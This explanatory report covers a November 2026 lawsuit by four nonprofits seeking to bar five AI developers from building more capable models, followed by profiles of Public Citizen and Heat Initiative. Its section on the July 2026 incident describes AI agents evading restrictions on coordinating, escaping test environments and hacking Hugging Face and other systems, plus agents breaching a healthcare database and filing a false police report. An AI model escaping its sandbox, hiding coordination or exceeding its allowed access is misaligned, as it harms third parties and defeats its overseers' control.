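# The four nonprofits behind the November 2026 lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

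## What is the lawsuit, and who brought it?

On Thursday 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the five developers from building or releasing models more capable than the ones they already have. The case is about frontier AI, which here means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. The Associated Press broke the news that morning. Its reporter Swenson (2026) described the plaintiffs in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* as a coalition of online safety and consumer advocacy groups.

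Washington had set few rules by then. Congress had not regulated AI, though the Democrats had just won it back in the midterm elections and were talking about doing so, and President Trump had mostly encouraged the companies to police themselves. On 29 September OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies to commission outside safety checks and to track risks during training and after release. The accord has no mandatory timeline and no sanction, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The plaintiffs object to this kind of arrangement, writing that no other industry gets to regulate itself while making products this dangerous.

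### Four plaintiffs, seven defendants

The caption of the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists the plaintiffs by their legal names: Irreplaceable Education Fund; Public Citizen, Inc.; Heat Initiative, Inc.; and Future Tech Insights Inc. Future Tech Insights does business as the Alliance for Secure AI, and the press almost always uses that name, but its corporate and tax records may be under its legal name.

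News reports refer to five companies, but the complaint names seven defendants because it lists two entities each for OpenAI and SpaceX. The OpenAI defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) that runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The SpaceX defendants are SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp., which make up the company's AI arm and which press accounts such as CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) shorten to SpaceXSI. The other defendants are Anthropic PBC, Google LLC and Meta Platforms, Inc. Naming both of a company's entities is an ordinary precaution, because an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop doing it) mainly binds the parties to the case. If a plaintiff sues only one entity,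 the company may carry on through the other.

### The order they want

The plaintiffs ask for no money. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, or UCL, which starts at section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code and bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The UCL does not offer private plaintiffs damages. Its main remedy for them is an injunction, and the one they want has two parts.

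One part would bar the defendants from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most capable systems on the day of filing. The other, according to EconoTimes, would bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research aimed at building more capable ones. The newsletter writer Hetzscholdt (2026) gives the same terms in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, his analysis of the 63-page complaint.

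On those terms, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would stay on sale. A ceiling on capability would also seem to let a company fix a model, make it cheaper or make it safer, provided the result is no more capable than before. A Reuters story, republished by Claims Journal as *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), could suggest that even routine updates would have to stop, because it describes an order against further development of such products.

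A judge would have trouble applying "more capable," though, because models do not improve evenly. A new model may write better code than its predecessor but do no better, or slightly worse, at something else, so somebody would have to choose the tests. Each company also appears to have its own ceiling, so a developer that was behind its rivals on 12 November would have to stay behind them. Developers outside the case, including the Chinese ones that the Trump administration worries about, could carry on as they liked. The ban on autonomous AI research presumably allows engineers to direct an AI system to write code for them, but it is unclear how much of the work they could hand over before the system is "conducting" the research.

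### Five practices and a nuisance

What law have the companies broken, according to the plaintiffs? The fullest published list comes from a small AI news site, in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The plaintiffs call five practices unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then build better ones still;
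- developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack into other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in most or all cognitive domains. Superintelligence means AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks.

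Some of these practices are easier to challenge under the UCL than others. Because the UCL prohibits "unlawful" business practices, a practice that breaks another law also breaks the UCL. Hacking is the simplest case because state and federal statutes already prohibit breaking into computers, whereas no comparable statute prohibits a company from building AGI. Even for hacking, a court would still have to decide the legal consequences when a program breaks into a computer without an employee telling it to.

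Public nuisance may help fill that gap. A public nuisance is conduct that harms the health of many people at once or interferes with their use of their property, even if no law specifically bans it. The textbook example is a factory that pollutes a town's air. Swenson reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. According to Claims Journal, they rely on both past incidents and possible future harm. Judges are generally more willing to stop harm that is under way or imminent than harm that is only forecast, so the past incidents are easier to argue than the worst outcomes in the complaint, such as human extinction.

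The groups must also show that they themselves lost something. They claim that the companies' conduct forced them to divert resources from other planned work.

### The July 2026 escape

The complaint opens with an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The plaintiffs write that hundreds of AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks over many steps on their own, got out of supposedly protected environments inside the company, found a way onto the open internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI did not discover this until days later.

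The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. According to Hetzscholdt, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests with restrictions meant to keep the agents from coordinating, but the agents found ways to communicate anyway. They then exploited vulnerabilities, reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the production systems that run Hugging Face's live service. This is the plaintiffs' best-supported claim, because OpenAI acknowledged the incident, Hugging Face published its own findings, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, investigated parts of it.

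The plaintiffs say that after July, reports emerged that several of the companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of other autonomous cyberattacks and similar losses of control. They cite four incidents, saying that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. Bypassing a paywall is much less serious than breaking into a healthcare database.

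According to the news stories that Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs cite, OpenAI's models were responsible for the incidents in New Mexico and Australia, and Anthropic's for those in Philadelphia and Georgia. These are the only incidents the plaintiffs name in their opening paragraph, yet they want the same order against all five developers. Google, Meta and SpaceXSI will probably use this in their defense.

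### The companies' own warnings

The plaintiffs' main tactic against all five defendants is to quote the people in charge. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has compared building AI to "summoning the demon". Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. A Google DeepMind paper treated AGI by 2030 as plausible and listed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote about the need to keep superintelligence under human control.

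The most recent of these warnings came on 10 November, two days before the suit, when Anthropic amended the registration statement for its sale of shares to the public. According to the plaintiffs, the company told investors in the amended statement that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover.

Quoting the defendants' own statements is a clever way to build a complaint, because a defendant that calls the danger far-fetched has to contradict its own chief executive or a document it has just filed with securities regulators. The quotations are also evidence that the companies knew of the risk, since a company that has described a risk in public cannot easily claim that nobody foresaw it.

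Still, these quotations are uneven as evidence. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Musk's remark about a demon dates from 2014. Swenson also gives the other half of Amodei's estimate, a 3 in 4 chance that AI goes well. Zuckerberg's remark lists concerns without predicting anything. Companies also write the risk sections of share offerings as broadly as they can to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. None of these people was conceding that a product now on sale breaks California law.

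The companies admit that they do not fully understand how their models work inside, and Hetzscholdt also thinks the plaintiffs treat that admission as though it meant the companies cannot control them. Aircraft and medicines are not perfectly predictable either, but society permits both because people can test them, monitor them and limit their use. He finds the evidence of real safety problems substantial but the case for this injunction "considerably more difficult". That seems about right, although the July incident is a problem for the comparison with aircraft because the monitoring took days to work.

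The press release goes further than the complaint on bioweapons. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) refers to systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". The incidents at the front of the complaint nearly all involve computer access. That part of the complaint mentions bioweapons as a risk the companies have described, but cites no incident involving them.

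### Florida's request, and where the case stands

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, made a similar request before the nonprofits did. He sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September he asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. His request is narrower than the nonprofits' because it concerns one developer and would let work continue under supervision, though he also sued Altman personally and the nonprofits have sued no individuals. After the September motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place.

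OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, added that the company wanted AI policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". The nonprofits' suit comes closer to covering the whole industry than Florida's does. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. Claims Journal reports that they want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. The nonprofits' proposed ban on autonomous AI research is similar but has no such exception. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit with the opposite complaint, in which the plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

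On 13 November, the day after the filing, Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the nonprofits' case and no response from any defendant. The case number is blank in the copy of the complaint on the website of the plaintiffs' lead law firm. Meta declined to comment to Reuters, and the other companies did not immediately reply.

The seven defendants' silence in court meant little at that stage, because California gives a defendant 30 days from formal delivery of the complaint to respond. None of them had to file anything before mid-December. A defendant has the same 30 days to seek a move to federal court, but that would be difficult here. The plaintiffs sue under a state statute, and several defendants have their headquarters in California, which generally rules out a transfer based on the two sides being from different states. The companies would probably have to argue that the dispute depends on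 federal law.

### The lawyers, and the question of money

The first page of the complaint names three lawyers. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, now has his own firm, Platkin LLP, in Newark. He is not licensed in California and, according to a note beside his name, will ask the court for permission to appear in this case. Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow LLP, in Los Angeles, and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, in Washington, are both members of the California bar. The signature page lists more lawyers.

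Platkin's clients are private groups that must prove a loss of their own, whereas an attorney general can invoke a consumer protection law on behalf of the public. The suit looks a little like the state cases against OpenAI because Platkin used to be an attorney general.

Neither Swenson nor the Reuters story in Claims Journal identifies who brought the four groups together or who is paying the lawyers. Tax records may eventually give a partial answer about who is paying. Most larger American nonprofits must file a public return each year, Form 990, which shows income, spending, senior pay and the highest-paid outside contractors, including law firms. It usually omits donors' names. A group that keeps its books by the calendar year does not have to file its 2026 return until May 2027, and can extend that to November.

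A nonprofit's tax category determines how much it may lobby and whether its donors get a tax deduction. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in exchange the law limits its lobbying and keeps it out of election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy group that may lobby without that limit, but its donors get no deduction. Many organisations run one of each under nearly the same name, so it matters which one a set of figures belongs to.

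A young project may not file its own tax return. It can operate inside a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that houses the project and receives money on its behalf. The project's income is then reported only as part of the sponsor's much larger totals. Sometimes the only trace of that money is in the filings of a foundation that gave it, which must list the foundation's grants and may say what each one was for.

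## What is Public Citizen, and how did it come to work on AI?

Public Citizen, the best known of the four plaintiffs, is a consumer advocacy group in Washington. Most of its work is unrelated to AI. It campaigns for public health insurance, cheaper prescription drugs, renewable power and less corporate money in politics. It became a regular critic of the AI industry in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

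### A consumer group with its own law firm

Ralph Nader founded Public Citizen in 1971. He had made his name with *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 book about dangerous American cars, and he wanted a permanent organisation to press companies and regulators on behalf of consumers. He stepped down as president in 1980. Joan Claybrook, a former head of the federal car safety agency, ran the group from 1982 until 2009, when Robert Weissman succeeded her. Public Citizen's *California Should Require OpenAI To Pay Back Nonprofit Sector* (2024) lists Weissman as co-president. He shares the job with Lisa Gilbert, previously the executive vice president.

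In 1972 Nader and the lawyer Alan Morrison set up the Public Citizen Litigation Group, in effect an in-house law firm. It sues on behalf of the organisation's members and represents individual consumers.

One of Public Citizen's better-known fights was over ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment and that can cause cancer. Its health researchers wanted the federal workplace safety agency to set an emergency limit on workers' exposure. In 1983 a federal appeals court refused to order the emergency limit but told the agency to speed up work on a permanent rule, which it issued the following year.

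The group also takes on companies directly, sometimes over small sums. The online retailer KlearGear demanded $3,500 from a Utah couple because of a bad review, then reported the unpaid money as a debt. Public Citizen's lawyers sued on the couple's behalf, KlearGear never defended itself, and in 2014 a judge awarded the couple more than $300,000.

Public Citizen joined an environmental group and a trade union in 2017 to challenge President Trump's order that federal agencies scrap two regulations for every new one. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2018 because the plaintiffs had not shown that they had suffered the kind of harm the law requires for standing, the right to bring a case. They amended their complaint and lost on the same ground in 2019. California has its own rules on standing, so the ruling does not decide the question in San Francisco, but it shows that experienced litigators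 can fail to establish standing.

Public Citizen did not ask a judge in any of these cases to stop private companies from developing a product. It is also relying on outside lawyers this time. The complaint lists three lawyers on its first page, and none of them works for Public Citizen.

### Two organisations under one name

The plaintiff is Public Citizen, Inc., a 501(c)(4) advocacy group. Its sister organisation, the Public Citizen Foundation, is a 501(c)(3) charity that pays for research, public education and litigation. Public Citizen's website reflects this split, with one page for joining or renewing a membership and another for tax-deductible gifts. It also has pages for giving by will, from retirement accounts and through life insurance, which suggests that many supporters are older.

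Public Citizen gets most of its money from individual members and donors and from foundation grants. It takes nothing from corporations or governments, so it can attack any company without worrying about losing a sponsor. The policy does allow grants from private foundations, some of which were endowed with technology fortunes.

Each organisation files its own Form 990. Only Public Citizen, Inc. is suing, so the defendants could argue that money the Foundation spent on AI research is not a loss to Public Citizen, Inc.

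Public Citizen's counts of its supporters vary. J.B. Branch, who leads its work on AI, told Congress in written testimony in December 2025 that it had more than one million members and supporters (*From Principles to Policy*, 2025). A month later, a Public Citizen press release (2026) put the number at 500,000. A group can reasonably count dues-payers in one place and everyone on its mailing list in another, but neither of these numbers is a count of paid members.

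### The pause it asked for in 2023

Branch also told Congress that Public Citizen was at the forefront of responsible AI "long before ChatGPT became mainstream". The earliest of the group's own AI reports he cited there, *Sorry in Advance!* (Claypool and Hunt, 2023), came out on 18 April 2023, nearly five months after ChatGPT. In it, Rick Claypool, a research director at the group, and Cheyenne Hunt, its advocate on Big Tech, warned that businesses were rushing out generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material) and that a wide range of harms would follow.

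They wanted development to stop for a while. "Until meaningful government safeguards are in place," they wrote, in a passage that Common Dreams quoted, "we need a pause." Four weeks earlier the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had made a similar call in an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months.

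Public Citizen had different reasons for wanting a pause. It was worried about what companies were already selling. *A.I. Is Already Harming Democracy, Competition, Consumers, Workers, Climate, and More*, its note asking newspaper editors to support a pause, explicitly set aside the "frightening threats" that might come with later technology.

Public Citizen made a similar argument in an undated set of recommendations from around the same time. It said the known risks of generative AI were enough to justify "an extended pause on further development and deployment", and mentioned the "extraordinary but more speculative risks" only in passing. It reasoned that a pause would only postpone some benefits, whereas some of the harms might be impossible to undo. The group added that generative AI needed strict rules with or without a moratorium.

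After that the group mostly stopped writing about the pause and wrote about particular uses of AI instead. A 2023 report, *Chatbots Are Not People*, criticised companies for giving their products humanlike features that mislead users. Weissman and a colleague, Savannah Wooten, published another report in February 2024 on AI in warfare. Later in 2024 the group and four other organisations, including the AFL-CIO trade union federation's technology institute, wrote to two senators who were preparing AI legislation. In Public Citizen's announcement of the letter, *Five Leading Consumer, Workers' Rights and Tech Groups Call for Comprehensive Guardrails*, Gilbert called unchecked AI an "existential threat to consumers, workers, and our democracy". Gilbert seems to have used "existential" in the looser, everyday sense, whereas people who work on AI risk normally use it to mean human extinction or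 something close to it.

### Four letters about OpenAI

The group's longest AI campaign was about charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its California registration committed it to research for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It later set up a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to attract investors. In November 2023 that board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within days he had returned and most of the directors who removed him had left.

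Weissman thought this showed who was really in charge. On 9 January 2024 he wrote to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, who oversees charities in the state. Public Citizen (2024) urged Bonta to investigate whether he should seek to dissolve the nonprofit. A charity has to serve its charitable purpose, and Public Citizen argued that the nonprofit had stopped doing this if it no longer controlled the business and the business was pursuing profit. In that case, it said, California law would require the attorney general to seek the nonprofit's dissolution and move its assets to other charitable work.

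Public Citizen had a precedent in mind for this, according to the trade publication Redmond Channel Partner (2024). When the health insurer Blue Cross of California became a for-profit company in the 1990s, the conversion created two charitable foundations with more than $3 billion between them. Public Citizen wanted something similar from OpenAI, such as an independent foundation for AI safety.

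The second letter, on 5 March, drew on Elon Musk's recent lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*, Musk's complaint supported the view that OpenAI had commercial reasons for no longer publishing details of how it trained its models. The letter also raised OpenAI's investment in Figure, a robotics company, through a fund that Altman reportedly owned himself. Musk was a weak witness on the first point, since he had a rival AI company by then. The point about the fund's ownership was stronger because it did not depend on his word.

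By its third letter, later in 2024, Public Citizen had more facts to cite. Senior safety staff had left OpenAI, and the company had replaced their team with a group under Altman. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had not known in advance that the company was releasing ChatGPT. *California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and Valuation* also addressed how much the nonprofit's assets were worth. A sale of employees' shares had valued the company at $86 billion, and Public Citizen argued that any valuation of the nonprofit's assets should include its controlling interest in the business, because control of a company has value beyond a share of its profits.

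That autumn, as OpenAI planned to become an ordinary for-profit, Public Citizen sent a fourth letter, which focused on OpenAI's cap on investors' returns. The first investors could make at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. If OpenAI became extremely profitable, the right to that excess could be worth more than everything else the nonprofit owned. Removing the cap without paying the nonprofit for it would give that money to investors.

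Some of the group's allies in this fight are now its opponents in court. The Markup (2025) reported that Meta had written to Bonta in December 2024 urging him to stop the conversion, and that Musk was suing to block it. Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers in the November case, also campaigned against the restructuring.

OpenAI changed its plan in 2025 so that the nonprofit would keep control and receive a large stake in the business. Public Citizen still objected. On 12 September 2025, according to its list of publications, the group asked Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. Public Citizen had been saying since January 2024 that the nonprofit was no longer independent of the company, and giving it more shares would not have fixed that.

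The campaign failed. In October 2025 both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead with conditions. It produced OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, the two OpenAI entities that Public Citizen is now suing.

### Grok, Sora and model laws

In 2025 the group also opposed individual products. On 28 August it joined a coalition that asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of the federal government. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Musk's AI company, which has since become part of SpaceX. The group criticised the deal that the government's purchasing agency made for Grok in September, and on 29 October it wrote to the budget office again, this time about what it called accuracy and bias violations.

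Complaining about bias was shrewd. In July 2025 Trump had signed an order against "woke" AI in government, which said that ideological bias can make a model's output less accurate. Public Citizen considered the order a bogus attempt to get Grok into federal agencies, but a rule against biased models gave it an argument that the administration could not easily call partisan.

In November 2025 Public Citizen wrote to Altman demanding that OpenAI withdraw its video generator, Sora 2, from the public, and sent a copy to Congress (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI accused of 'consistent and dangerous pattern' rushing product to market*). Branch, who wrote the letter, said his biggest concern was democracy, because people remember the first video they see of an event even if it turns out to be fake. He also said that users were making fetish videos of women that got past OpenAI's ban on nudity.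 OpenAI had tightened its rules after complaints from celebrities' families and an actors' union, which Branch said was "all well and good if you're famous".

That letter is the closest the group came in 2025 to requesting the kind of order it now wants, because it asked OpenAI to take a product off the market entirely. But Branch's complaint was that OpenAI had skipped the testing it should have done before release, and the demand covered only that product. He did not ask OpenAI to stop building more capable models.

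Meanwhile, the group wrote model laws, draft bills that state legislators can adopt or adapt. On 29 August 2025 it published one on insurers' use of AI to decide what health care to cover, and on 9 October it published another on manipulative chatbots aimed at children. By January 2026 it was promoting a bill that would bar anyone under 18 from using AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner.

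### Branch goes to Congress

Model state laws are of little use if a national law or order can override them, so Public Citizen spent much of 2025 fighting this kind of federal preemption. Republicans in Congress wanted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. By June, Public Citizen and its allies had gathered support from more than 60,000 people for rejecting the proposal, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Supporters tried again in the annual defense bill and failed.

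Branch testified to the House Financial Services Committee on 10 December 2025, just after a draft presidential order on the same subject leaked. He said the order would use federal lawsuits to get what Congress had refused to pass. Trump signed a version of it the next day.

Branch instead wanted Congress to set minimum protections for the whole country and let states add stricter ones as new harms appeared. He argued that states had acted only because Congress had not, and that two decades of social media had shown that technology companies' promises were unreliable. Besides chatbots, he covered the treatment of workers, AI in banking and the possibility that investors had inflated an AI bubble.

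Branch said that large technology and electronics companies had put more than $764.5 million into politics in 2024 and 2025. By his own account, 46 per cent of that came from Musk alone, so the total reflects Musk's political spending about as much as the rest of the industry's. Without Musk, it is about $413 million, which is still a great deal of money.

### After the July escape

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 gave the group a much more dramatic example. Reports soon emerged that the escaped agents had affected a company besides Hugging Face. They had exploited a weakness in a customer's system hosted by Modal Labs, a cloud computing firm, though Modal said its own infrastructure was intact. Altman was in Washington that week, and Branch said Congress should not let him leave without questioning him in public.

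Public Citizen asked for hearings, mandatory incident reports, independent safety evaluations and official oversight of exceptionally capable models before release. It also wanted the federal government to have emergency powers, so that companies alone would not decide whether to pause or disable a dangerous model. This was a step towards a halt, since the government could have stopped a particular system once it had misbehaved, but developers could otherwise have carried on.

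On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies warned in a published letter of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks by AI. According to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, the companies wanted governments to fund cyber defence and to give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI.

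Branch answered the same day in Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, accusing the companies of crying for help with a danger they had created while paying lobbyists to weaken the rules that might contain it. If the threat justified urgent government action, he said, it also justified binding rules and independent oversight of the companies. His point about consistency is fair, but hospitals would need better defences whoever was to blame.

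Branch also said it was hard to take the companies seriously. Eleven weeks later his organisation joined a complaint that takes their warnings seriously. After listing the catastrophes that the developers have described, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." These positions are compatible, since a company can be right about a danger and insincere about wanting to reduce it, but the defendants' lawyers may still quote Branch's remark.

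In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, and Public Citizen published a call for investigations, *Big Tech's Recklessness Warrants Civil and Criminal Investigation*.

### What the polls support

Public Citizen has long used opinion polls to argue that politicians lag behind the public on AI. Its April 2026 memo, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, opens by claiming that voters in both parties overwhelmingly support "aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI". The press release, *Americans Want an Aggressive Crackdown on AI*, goes further, claiming that voters "unanimously" reject self-regulation.

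The memo compiles other organisations' surveys, and they are more mixed than that. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It* gives these results, among many others:

| View | Share who agreed | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and security need rules | 97% of adults | Gallup, September 2025 |
| The US should take a careful approach to developing AI | 8 in 10 voters | Fox News, December 2025 |
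| AI development should slow down | 72% of voters | YouGov, August 2023 |
| AI development needs to slow down | 66% of Americans | Ipsos, March 2026 |
| Advanced AI needs an "immediate pause" until proven safe | 64% of adults | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 |
| Nobody should ever develop "expert-level" AI | 17% of adults | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 |

Nearly everyone wants rules and a solid majority wants a slowdown, but few want an outright ban. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, another 40 per cent wanted a halt to expert-level AI until developers could show it was safe and controllable, so most opponents of the technology would accept it under those conditions. The poll has some value, but its exact wording matters more than usual because the institute campaigns for the policy it asked about. People who back a pause in a survey also may not have thought about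 its drawbacks.

Independent polling since then has found similar but milder views. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an October 2026 AP-NORC survey in which 8 in 10 also wanted AI kept under human control. People who think AI is moving too fast may not want a court to freeze it.

By the day of the lawsuit, the menu on Public Citizen's website was promoting an article called "Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately". In September that spot had promoted a piece about the number of lobbyists working on AI, which suggests the group published the article in the autumn, though the menu is weak evidence of the date. The headline goes beyond the polls in the April memo. Only the Future of Life Institute's question mentioned anything immediate, and 64 per cent is a clear majority but not a huge one.

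The headline also marks a change in the group's demands. On 27 August Branch still wanted binding rules and oversight, and in September the group wanted investigators. It seems to have resumed calling for a general halt between then and 12 November.

Claypool and Hunt had already asked for a pause in 2023, three and a half years before the lawsuit. Their request was broader in one way, since the group's recommendations covered the deployment of generative AI as well as its development, while the proposed injunction would leave today's models on sale. The group's reasons have changed more than its request. In 2023 it set aside the risk of human extinction and argued from harms that were already happening. The complaint it signed in 2026 includes extinction on the second page of its argument, next to a list of break-ins that happened after the group's first request.

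## What is Heat Initiative?

Heat Initiative is a child safety group that publicly pressures technology companies, mostly over the sexual abuse and exploitation of children online. Sarah Gardner started it in 2023 to make Apple search its customers' cloud storage for child sexual abuse images. Its first big AI project, a test of chatbots that children use, came out in September 2025.

### The people from Thorn

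Gardner had spent ten years at Thorn, where she was vice president of external affairs. Thorn, which the actor Ashton Kutcher co-founded, is a nonprofit that builds software for finding child sexual abuse images. According to Tech Policy Press' *Sarah Gardner*, she helped develop a plan to rid the internet of such images that led to a $63 million investment. That profile calls her a co-founder of Heat, which began with a staff of two, while World Without Exploitation's *Sarah Gardner* calls her its founder.

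The other employee was Lily Rhodes, the director of strategic operations, who also came from Thorn. Brooke Istook, now Heat's president and chief strategy officer, came from Thorn too. According to World Without Exploitation's *Brooke Istook*, she helped build tools that more than 12,000 investigators have used to identify child victims. Lennon Torres, the campaign and programs manager, works with survivors and families who want to tell their stories publicly.

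Heat's first campaign, like Thorn's work, was based on the assumption that software can find abuse images on a large scale if companies agree to use it.

### What Apple planned to do

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check the photos customers kept in iCloud, its online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse. Other large companies already checked uploads on their own servers, but Apple wanted to do part of the checking on the iPhone itself, and most of the debate over the plan was about that.

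The plan relied on hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from files. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects American companies' reports of abuse images, shares lists of hashes for known images. A company can compare its users' files with the list without anybody looking at the pictures. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so Apple developed NeuralHash. As Heat Initiative (2026) explains in a report on Apple, NeuralHash gives the same code for a photo that someone has cropped, resized or slightly edited.

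When a customer uploaded a photo, the phone would have calculated the photo's code and compared it with a scrambled copy of the list. The phone would have sent the result to Apple with the photo, but Apple could not have read it until the account had about 30 matches. An employee would then have looked at the matching photos and reported any that did show abuse to NCMEC, which works with the police. The system could recognise only images already on the list, so it would have missed new photographs of abuse.

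Apple paused the plan in September 2021 after an outcry from privacy groups and dropped it in December 2022. That same month, it let customers turn on end-to-end encryption for their iCloud photos, so that only the customer's own devices can unlock them.

### The case against scanning, and Heat's answer

The critics mainly objected that the software could not distinguish hashes of abuse images from hashes of other pictures, such as banned political cartoons. A government could therefore order Apple to add pictures of its own choosing. Apple said in 2021 that it would refuse such orders and would use only hashes that child protection organisations in at least two countries had supplied, but a national law can override a company's policy.

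Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, also objected on principle. He argued in The Intercept's *New Group Attacking iPhone Encryption Backed by U.S. Political Dark-Money Network* (2023) that private files and photos deserve more protection than almost anything else people own, and that society should limit what it gives up "to fight even heinous crime".

By 2023 Apple agreed with its critics, and Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, explained why in a letter to Gardner. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would create new vulnerabilities for thieves to exploit, and that a tool for finding one kind of content could lead to demands to search for other kinds, such as political or religious material. He also mentioned innocent people who had got into trouble over ordinary pictures of their babies.

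The point about baby pictures is weaker than the others. In the best-known case, Google reported a father who had photographed his son for a doctor. Google's software had judged a new picture to be abusive, whereas Apple planned to match pictures already known to be abusive. NeuralHash could also make mistakes, and within two weeks of the announcement programmers had produced two unrelated images with the same code. Apple had included the 30-match threshold and the human check to catch errors like that.

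Gardner told The Intercept that data privacy was vital but that people were confusing it with the protection of "known illegal content". She has also argued that abused children have a right to privacy, which they lose each time someone shares the images. Heat's spokesman, Kevin Liao, said the group wanted the 2021 plan back but would accept another way of screening iCloud.

Apple could instead check many customers' photos on its own servers, as its competitors do, because its end-to-end encryption for photos is optional and the company still holds the keys for people who have not turned it on. That would not answer Green's objection to searching private files, but it would avoid putting the search tool on everyone's phone. For customers who have turned the encryption on, Apple would have to scan on the phone or not at all.

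### A plane over Cupertino

Heat chooses one company, makes a short demand and embarrasses the company until it agrees. *Detect CSAM in iCloud* (Gardner, 2023), an email to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, gave him a week's notice that Gardner was going public. She asked Apple to detect, report and remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in iCloud, and to give users a proper way to report it. In his letter of reply, Neuenschwander rejected the scanning but said Apple was interested in making it easier for users to report abuse to the police, so the two sides were closer on user reporting than the publicity suggested.

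On 12 September 2023, the day Apple unveiled a new iPhone, Heat Initiative (2023) announced that it was flying a plane over the company's headquarters with a banner reading "Dear Apple, Detect Child Sexual Abuse in iCloud". It also took out a full-page advertisement in The New York Times and drove a mobile billboard around the building. Activist investors were also pressing Apple on the issue, according to 9to5Mac.

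The campaign continued in June 2026, when Heat and its partners demonstrated at Apple's developer conference, this time with Gardner locked to a tree. It was their fifth action at the company's headquarters, according to UltraViolet's *At WWDC, Advocates Demand New CEO John Ternus Stop Enabling the Spread*.

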